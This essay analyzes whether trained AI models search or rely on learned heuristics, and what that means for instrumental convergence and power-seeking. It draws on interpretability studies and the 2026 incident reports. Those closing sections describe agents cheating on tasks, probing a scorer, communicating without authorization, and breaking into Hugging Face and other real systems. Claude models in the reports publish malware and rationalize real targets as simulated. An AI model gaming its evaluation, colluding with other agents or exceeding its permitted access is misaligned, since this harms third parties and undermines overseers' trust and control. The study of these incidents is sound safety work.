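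Tarsney's strongest result concerns a choice between two situations, one of which extends the range available in the other in every direction. An agent will always choose the wider range unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. The proof is that whatever the agent would do in the narrower situation, in the wider one it can shift a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This doesn't depend on rearranging anyone's values, so Thorstad's point about the robber doesn't apply to it. Tarsney suggests that survival and all-purpose resources often extend an agent's range in roughly this way.

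Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the others equally likely. Another lets it raise any one to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one terrible outcome prefers the first situation, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two situations by power predicts both choices.

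The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility would rank anything above it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive if some AI agents have a good chance of getting such power. Those agents would still have to weigh the risk of failing and how well they could do without such power. If AI agents operate in a world like ours, where nobody can hope to control everything and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting their behavior.

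This means that stronger optimization can make a system more dangerous, but the danger does not rise in proportion to the strength. Making an agent somewhat stronger might not make it more inclined to seize power until it is strong enough to have a real chance of succeeding.

### What follows from strength alone?

An agent can have near-absolute power without taking power from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and peppers, but who would each go along with anyone who asked for something else. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Strength alone therefore gives an agent a reason to want more control, but it has a reason to take that control from people only if its goals conflict with theirs. An agent with exactly the right objective would count the harm of taking over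 as a reason not to do it.

The Goodhart argument applies only if the objective is wrong from the start, and in the experiments so far the damage has been easy to undo. When the gold score fell, the model wrote worse answers, and the researchers could go back to an earlier version. A sufficiently strong system could stop them from going back. According to the instrumental convergence argument, it would also have a reason to, since letting people change its objective would usually get in the way of its current one. The two arguments are therefore much more worrying together than separately.

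These arguments support the view that the worst outcomes require strong optimization, but not that danger rises in proportion to it. Optimizing a proxy usually helps before it hurts, and the point at which it starts to hurt depends on the quality of the proxy.

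## Do trained models search, or do they run on learned heuristics?

Instrumental convergence is an argument about systems that choose actions for their expected results. A model that runs on learned heuristics might never compare results, so it matters which kind of system training produces. Researchers can partly determine this by tracing the computations inside trained networks.

Researchers often use the 2019 definition of an optimizer from Hubinger and colleagues, which requires internal search guided by an objective represented in the system. A trained model that meets this definition is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

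### Why look at the mechanism?

Hubinger and colleagues defined optimizers by mechanism rather than effect for two main reasons. Their definition rules out trivial goals, such as a brick's goal of behaving like a brick, and knowing a system's internal objective should help predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to search for a route to the door or to something red, and either would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that searches for red things would skilfully navigate to the furniture. By contrast, the forum post *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* expects a model that doesn't optimize to break in unfamiliar situations, but not to pursue something that nobody wanted.

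This reasoning assumes that search gives a system a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

### When would training produce search?

They expected search to be most useful in varied environments, and they used a toy model to explain why. Training can supply only a limited amount of optimization power, *P* bits. It can use them to tune the model's responses directly, or it can use some of them to build a search procedure. If there are *N* kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, then

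optimization per situation = (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

where *x* is the number of bits that the search procedure adds in each situation and *f*(*x*) is the number of bits it takes to build. For example, suppose that *P* is 1,000 and that a procedure adding 20 bits takes 600 to build. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone provides 100 bits for each, while building the procedure provides only 40 + 20 = 60. With 100 kinds, tuning alone provides 10 bits and building the procedure provides 4 + 20 = 24. Tuned responses have to cover every situation in advance, but a search procedure can work on whichever one comes up.

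Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A program that finds a path through any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected a bias toward simple solutions to favour search. They expected the same of larger models and of networks that can save intermediate results, and thought that learning to predict people might encourage search because people often optimize. Narrow tasks and penalties on running time should discourage it. Building a search program in around the network should too, because the network then has less to do.

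In 2019 they thought most models were probably networks of highly tuned heuristics, since developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. Chess seemed to them an exception, because a network that learned to play it well without a built-in search program would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally.

### Can a network play chess without searching?

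In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how the chess program Stockfish would rate a move, using 15 billion ratings of moves in positions from human games. To play, their system rates every legal move and picks the best, without working through any replies. It solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles and reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

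The result is weaker evidence than it seems that heuristics are enough for strong chess. The program around the network compares options, though only one move deep. The experiment also doesn't show how the network arrives at each rating, so the network could be looking ahead internally.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that another strong chess network does look ahead. They studied the network that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the search program it normally runs with. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves in a single pass and a weaker network doesn't. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version of the board. They then copied the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original run and recorded how much less likely the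 correct move became.

Changing the network's activity at the square where the player's *following* move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the 61 squares with no special role, the effect was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple classifier could identify the later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

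This is good evidence of look-ahead, but looking ahead along one line of play isn't the same as comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that Leela considers more than one line, though Leela's behaviour depends heavily on the position.

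Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its computation into small features, such as one that marks squares defended by an enemy rook, and traced which features influenced each candidate move. The 100 most influential features for the top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. This looks as if the network evaluates different moves separately. But its last step scores each move using the move's start and end squares, so a network that relied on heuristics might also show some separation.

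One of their examples shows the limits of whatever evaluation the network does. White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns, seemingly irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the right move rose to 92%. A search one move deep would have found the checkmate with the pawn still on the board.

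### When habits override look-ahead

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) suggest an explanation for such mistakes. They studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues and worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the network favoured the right move partway through, but the final layers replaced it. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move.

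Look-ahead seemed to be working normally in these puzzles. The later moves of the solution still influenced the network's output, and a classifier could predict them with up to 79% accuracy. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had "forgotten". The same change made it fail some ordinary puzzles it had solved before, though it gained four times as many as it lost.

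So Leela's network contains both look-ahead and learned heuristics, and in some positions the heuristics determine its move. An investigator who found the look-ahead and assumed it determined the network's moves would be wrong about those positions.

### A network that plans its way through a puzzle

The clearest example of a learned optimizer comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network trained on the game represents a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

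Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network plans, which it learned to do through reinforcement learning without being programmed to. The network stores its intended moves in grids of numbers, each linked to a direction. A high number in the "right" grid, for instance, means that the network plans to move a box on that square right. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so another path can form. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

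To check that the network relies on these grids, the researchers repeatedly erased what the grids had stored from earlier steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path grids lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 grids that didn't represent paths lowered it by only 10.5%. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained separately.

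They conclude that learned optimizers that act as agents do exist. This network can reasonably count as one, because it generates paths, evaluates them and keeps the best. Whether it has an explicit objective is more debatable. The numbers in the grids work rather like estimates of how good each move is, but they leave out the small penalty that training imposed for every step. The network tends to choose short paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner. Its objective therefore seems to differ from the training objective, though harmlessly.

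The result also fits the predictions from 2019. The network can carry information from one step to the next, and Sokoban levels vary so much that a fixed list of responses would not help much.

### Do language models plan their rhymes?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found signs of planning in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before writing any of the second line, the model activated internal features for "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and change the words leading up to it. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

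Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same kind of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took each model's average activity at the end of lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another. Adding this difference at a single point often made the model switch rhymes and changed the earlier words in the line. For example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and appears in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

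Two other studies from 2026 make that conclusion look too strong. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest ones, a classifier could predict the second line's rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a line with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B switched rhymes, up to 63% of the time. The other models kept using information from the last word of the first line.

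A model can rhyme without planning ahead, by writing most of the second line and then looking back at the first when it needs a rhyme. Maar and colleagues intervened at the last word of the first line, so a changed rhyme doesn't by itself show that the model had chosen one in advance. The changes to the words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether changes in a line's wording prepare for its rhyme. When they steered Qwen 3 models toward a new rhyme, the line's wording changed, but the new wording made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old wording did. The models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but did little to build a line around it.

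The same models planned better over shorter distances. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to anticipate the noun before it writes the article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Switching off its features for the noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening the corresponding features in smaller models helped them write "an" correctly. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves with scale but develops piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks.

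They also suggest a reason why planning isn't more common. During pretraining, a model that would have written "a" still continues from the correct text, which contains "an". In reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake, so failing to plan hurts its performance more. If they are right, models with more reinforcement learning should plan more, and studies of small open models may be weak evidence about the leading ones.

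None of these experiments clearly shows search. A model that settles on "rabbit" and writes toward it is looking ahead, but it may not have compared "rabbit" with anything else. The closest evidence is that Claude activated "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time, which suggests that it had at least two options.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

The best evidence for heuristics comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing intermediate steps. They replaced parts of each model's activity with its activity on other problems to find which components mattered, then examined individual neurons.

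In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and makes those answers more likely. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem falls in a certain range. No single rule gives the answer 158, but the small effects of many neurons add up to it. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to get the answers right. "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" matches 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules and calls this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

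The study shows that a model can get the right answers to a class of problems without learning the general procedure. It is weaker evidence about whether models search, because subtraction doesn't require comparing options. A model could easily use small rules for arithmetic and still plan when it writes a poem or plays a game.

### Search in text and tools

These experiments concern what a network does internally, but a system can search even if the network inside it does not, as the coding agent does when it tests several repairs. Reasoning models can search in their chains of thought, where the text records the approaches the model has tried and their results. Sandmann and colleagues describe these models as guiding a search through possible chains of thought.

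Repeated sampling spreads the search over separate attempts. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 1 attempt out of 50, and an automatic test can recognize a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even if the model does no searching within any attempt. If the test accepts bad solutions, however, more sampling may just produce more bad solutions that pass. A model with access to tools can also write and run a conventional search program.

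Chess shows how much an outside search program can add to a trained network's play. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included Leela and AlphaZero, an earlier chess system from DeepMind, with and without their search programs. Each search program uses the network's suggestions to choose which lines of play to explore, and its estimates of who is winning to evaluate those lines.

| System | Rating without search | Rating with 400 search simulations | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
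|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |

Leela's gain of 566 Elo points means that the version with search would be expected to score about 96% in a match against the version without it. Some of the gain comes from the network's estimates of who is winning, which the version without search does not use. But a version that chose moves using only those estimates was rated 2418, so most of the gain requires search, and judging the engine by its network alone would greatly underestimate it.

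Written search is easier to monitor than search inside a network because people can read it, but the decision isn't always made in the writing. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases the model seems to have settled on the answer before writing the reasoning, so the text would be a misleading account of how it decided.

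### Is a heuristic just compressed search?

Developers can also move search from outside a network into its weights. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that Leela's released network was trained on games in which a search program explored many possible moves, and learned to predict how often the program had visited each one. A single pass through the network can therefore approximate the result of a long search, and using the improved network in the search program improves the next search. Sandmann and colleagues describe a similar process in reasoning models, where reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat chains of thought that led to correct answers.

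Search and heuristics therefore overlap. A heuristic may be what remains of a search that took place during training, and a network that learns from search may also learn to do some searching itself. It is more useful to ask how much of the optimization happened during training and how much happens at run time. The toy model from 2019 divides optimization in much the same way.

Compressing search into a network loses some playing strength. The transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations was rated 2299 in the tournament, while the version of Stockfish that supplied them was rated 2711. Leela's "forgotten" puzzles show that the losses can occur in unusual positions. Sandmann and colleagues gave those puzzles to the search program used in training, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The network had learned a preference for safety that works in most games, and it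 applied that preference even where the original search would have rejected it. Giving the engine enough search at run time corrected the mistakes.

A model's reliance on search can also vary from one input to the next. Cruz found this in chess, and *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* argues more generally that a model may act as an optimizer on some inputs and not on others. A test on familiar problems could therefore miss search that a model uses only on harder ones.

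One practical way to look for search is to give a system more time to compute, which often helps a system that searches but does little for one that only applies finished heuristics. The Sokoban network's solve rate rose by 4.7% when researchers showed it the first position ten times before letting it move. A model that looks weak in a quick test could therefore be much stronger in a longer run, without further training.

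## Can a system do serious harm without searching for it?

Some critics say that training mostly builds habits that certain situations trigger, and that a capable system with the wrong habits could do serious harm without searching. If they are right, regulators who concentrated on detecting search would miss dangerous models that run on learned heuristics. Others reply that habits good enough to be dangerous would have to achieve whatever search achieves, so the mechanism makes little difference.

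### A spacecraft that lands in the wrong place

Matthew Barnett made an early version of the critics' case in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020). He imagines training a program to land a spacecraft in a simple simulator. A landing pad is any patch of ground between two flags, but every pad in training also happens to be red. The program learns three fixed rules, which set the thrusters according to whether the red ground is to the left, to the right or directly below, and it never compares options. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the program will steer competently into the crater.

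As Barnett points out, the program located the red ground correctly, so even if we describe it as mistaken about where the pad is, learning more about the world wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake.

A program with three rules can't do much harm. Barnett argues that a program with the same structure could be extremely capable if its rules called on complicated subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines might search, but the top level would still only match situations to responses, and it could respond to the wrong feature of a situation.

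Evan Hubinger, whose 2019 paper with colleagues introduced learned optimizers, replied that this is just optimization with an objective that depends on a list of conditions. He expected that researchers could read such a list fairly easily. He also thought, though he was quite uncertain, that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would require optimization. Barnett answered that such an objective would be invented after the fact. When someone is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, it is more natural to say that they follow a rule than that they maximize the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin landed heads.

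Barnett's example shows that a system can aim at the wrong thing even when no search is at fault. An investigator who looked only for a misaligned search would miss the problem. But his more capable agent gets some of its strength from subroutines that search, so the example doesn't show that a system could do large-scale harm without any search.

### Do trained models pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, disputes the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward.

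In Turner's account, reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to change a model's weights. Suppose a developer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but if thoughts about the button never helped it earn reward, training has given it no reason to press the button.

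Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red ground in Barnett's simulator. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes without making that most people's main aim.

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, developed these ideas into shard theory. A shard is a learned tendency that influences decisions in certain situations. For example, one shard might lead an agent to pick up trash when some is in view. According to the theory, a trained agent's values consist of many shards. The agent might still plan, but its plans would serve whichever shards were active rather than a single fixed objective.

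An agent with no interest in reward can still have a motive to seek power. Turner himself uses instrumental convergence to explain why the robot would leave the button alone, because pressing it might turn the robot into one that no longer cared about trash. Pope adds that the robot would probably want control of the button for the same reason, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse.

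Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, so the algorithm would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models learn what reward is during pretraining. In a later essay he says models are more likely to pursue reward than he used to think, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He distinguishes pursuing reward from finding unintended solutions, which models often do. For example, a model may write a program that contains the expected test answers instead of calculating them.

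Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually toward modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which is good evidence against the most blatant kind of reward-seeking. But a model could choose actions because they bring reward, without tampering with anything. He concedes that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, because different motives can lead to the same behaviour. Critics add that training can produce a system that itself learns and plans at run time, and that we can't infer what such a system will pursue from how reward changed its weights.

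### When a narrow lesson spreads

Researchers have seen trained agents competently pursue the wrong thing. In the best-known early example, they trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game, on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

An agent might head for the end of a level because it searches for a route there or because it has a well-developed habit of moving right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem without assuming anything about the agent's internal structure, so its definition covers both cases. One of the paper's cases is a system that learns the wrong goal from a few examples, without reinforcement learning. The paper warns that consistent pursuit of an unintended goal could be catastrophic in a more powerful system.

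A later experiment showed that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour much more broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humanity, in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

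Later researchers explained the result in terms of personas. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and training it to deceive users about code seems to make it act more like a malicious character in general. OpenAI researchers found internal features associated with such characters and could make harmful answers more or less common by adjusting those features.

Learning to write insecure code changed how these models tended to behave, but it probably didn't make them much better at steering the world. A measure of optimization power could therefore have missed most of the increase in danger. However, a harmful answer in a conversation is far from a catastrophe, and a model is fairly easy to catch if its answers express a desire to enslave people.

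### Optimality is the tiger

The best-known reply to the idea that habits are safer is Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). It tells the story of a language model that seems to have every feature people might want for safety. The model has no desires and no memory between uses, can't think coherently for longer than the equivalent of about ten human seconds, and is mostly a collection of specialized tricks.

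The user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for something better, the model writes a short program that would repeatedly query the model for ideas and carry them out. The user doesn't run it, but Veedrac imagines what could have happened if they had. Copies of the model improve the program, add a shared record of results and shut down less organized copies. They eventually produce a system that ruthlessly pursues paperclips, although the model had no goal of creating one.

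Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from "being really, really good at general tasks", because this makes dangerous solutions available. Even if a user asked only for advice on running a paperclip factory, a sufficiently good adviser might help design technology that could kill everyone. In Veedrac's view, an agent is just a convenient way to carry out such solutions, and it could be a set of crude scripts. This is a reason to track optimization power rather than internal search or hidden motives.

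The story is persuasive about where search can happen. Developers now routinely let models run the programs they write, so they often skip the precaution that saves Veedrac's user. The story's weakest step is its assumption that the model is extraordinarily competent. Veedrac says that nothing in training selected for answers so much better than those the model had learned from, and calls it a coincidence that building a self-improving agent is such a good answer. But if the model relies on habits learned from ordinary text, its answers should mostly be ordinary too. The story depends on those habits working extremely well in a situation unlike anything in training.

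A commenter also objected that Veedrac treats agency as independent of optimization power, and thought the two were not independent under any reasonable definition. The commenter seems right if the aim is to predict what a system will do. A model that lists a thousand effective but dangerous plans has less effect on the world than one that carries out a single plan.

### Would good enough habits amount to search?

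A more general argument tries to supply the missing step. If a system reliably succeeds at hard tasks in new situations, then whatever happens inside it, its actions must be ones that lead to success, including gaining resources or preventing interference when that would help. In Yudkowsky's version, the world is such that certain actions would lead to more paperclips, regardless of how the machine works, and any process strong enough to find the most effective actions will find those too.

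This argument is hard to dispute for a system that could do anything that would help. It is much less convincing for a system that is very good at a limited range of tasks. A programming agent might finish slightly more of its work if it controlled more computers, but it could write excellent software without ever considering this. How much the argument matters depends on how often dangerous actions are necessary for success rather than just slightly helpful.

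In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, varied environments favour search over tuned responses. A commenter on Barnett's post made a similar point by asking why humans evolved to search over possible actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked as well. *Agents are dangerous* says that general-purpose search lets a system optimize anything its model of the world covers. It adds that the effect of having only part of this structure is very unclear, which is a large qualification if trained models mix search and habit.

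*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives a reason to expect that training won't favour inner search. Search may be compact, but running it takes computation and memory. A model with a fixed budget might do better by using those resources to run a better policy directly. Even if this argument is correct, it doesn't show that trained models will steer outcomes only weakly, because training could still favour control, such as continually correcting errors, and other kinds of goal-directed behaviour.

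### A dispute about power-seeking

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revived this disagreement in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He criticized the argument that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He said its proponents treat a vague story about incentives as a proof and assume that models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much more psychologically complex. He didn't rule out power-seeking, but he thought it could develop in messier ways, through traits that models pick up in training.

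A critic on a discussion forum replied that strong optimizers' tendency to seek power is general and also shows up in markets, games and biology. The critic argued that a system without this tendency in any form won't be powerful enough for what people ultimately want to do with it, and that even if developers built a useful one, someone else could build a stronger system that had the tendency.

Someone defending Amodei answered that knowing about an incentive doesn't mean acting on it. An AI programmer might understand that taking over the world would raise its chance of finishing a program and still just write the program, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximize the chance that the code gets written. People sometimes reason carefully about consequences, as they had to in order to reach the Moon, but experts in established fields often see the right move immediately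 and do worse when they try to work everything out from first principles. The critic thought that the power of reasoning about consequences is clearer where competition is fierce and tasks are open-ended than in ordinary expert work.

The defender explains better how a system can be very capable without having the goal of taking over. The critic's strongest point, about competition between developers, is a reason to worry about the AI industry as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular capable system is dangerous.

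*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a small experiment that helps show what is missing from the critic's case. It compared near-optimal policies for random goals in simple simulated environments with random policies. The goal-directed policies were less likely to stay in one state and tended to reach more states, as the theory of power-seeking predicts. But Xu and Rivera obtained these policies by solving for the best actions, so the results show what optimization favours and leave open whether training a large model produces something similar.

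### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents sent each other. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

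Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a practice program to obtain a secret piece of text. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found an unauthorized way to communicate. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret text without completing the task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers, so they tried to learn how it worked.

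About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for such information. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 for access or credentials that might be useful more generally. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

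Much of this looks like strong optimization. Agents divided up the work, compared approaches and recruited others for risky experiments. One agent decided against an experiment that could have helped the group because it judged that the experiment was more likely to ruin its own task than to reveal anything useful. Another, which had coordinated hundreds of agents, lost interest in Hugging Face when others found no sign that Hugging Face's systems were connected to their tasks. Instrumental convergence would also predict that agents seek access and credentials, although these agents sought them for a very limited purpose.

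Other parts look more like habit. Agents often joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group, which is odd for an agent pursuing only a high score. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some cases, which could explain this, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the training. One agent recognized that the attack was outside the task but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

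The agents' ethical restraint was also selective. One agent taking part in a break-in asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent in the break-in objected that this would be social engineering, meaning an attempt to manipulate a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. A system that consistently weighed harms would probably have worried more about the break-in than about the email. A learned aversion to manipulating people, triggered by the idea of contacting someone, explains the behaviour better.

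### Evidence that Claude explained away

Anthropic found similar incidents in its own evaluations. Claude models were supposed to break into fictional targets and were told they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic described three cases in July and later found a fourth. At first the company thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, but it revised this explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

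The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, obtained a login through it, and used the login to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received, one output at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized signs of the real internet in only 1% of its steps.

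Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it said so from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. An explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

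A second model, which Anthropic used only for research, lost access to its assigned target and spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet and attacked unrelated companies. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays.

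Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognized that the company it had targeted was real, but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. It acted against the company in about two-thirds of replays, with or without further evidence that the company was real. A notice saying that access wasn't permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in almost all of those replays the model only read information. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

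### Strong optimization or misapplied habit?

The models' persistence looks like strong optimization. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and kept finding new approaches when earlier ones failed, so it resembles Flint's optimizing systems, which keep moving toward a target despite disturbances. Its mistakes in interpreting evidence also mostly let it keep working, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have made it too cautious. When Anthropic interrupted the run with questions, Mythos 5 was twice as likely to admit possible harm if it was told its answer was private.

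But the models were willing to give up on their tasks. When Anthropic offered the research model a way to give up without penalty, it always gave up within four steps of finding that its target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the evaluation software kept it from stopping, and it went on to break into someone else's system.

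The effect of reminders is even harder to explain as the result of a fixed objective. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came right before its next action, 55% when it had taken one turn since the message, and 40% when it had taken three. The instruction was the same each time, so a planner whose objective included following it should have stopped at similar rates. The results fit better with a tendency for the model to continue whatever it has recently been doing.

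Training may also have taught models to treat strange situations as unreal. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. Most of these episodes were in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of design flaws. The situation in the incidents closely resembles those impossible tasks, and if the model learned the habit in training, it later used it where the consequences were real. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and such reasoning was rare and didn't become more common during training.

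Barnett's lander models part of this surprisingly well, because the Claude models also did skilled work after misjudging their situation or what they had permission to do. But the lander's rules supplied both its aim and its skill, whereas the Claude models could invent new ways around obstacles. Learned habits seem to have strongly influenced whether they attacked real systems, and their ability to find and combine methods determined how far they got.

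Anthropic's later tests suggest that this influence can differ greatly between models of similar or greater ability. In simulated tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its restricted environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Claude Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, never tried. Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with steps easy enough to test willingness rather than skill. None of the eight regular models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking carried it out in 38% of runs.

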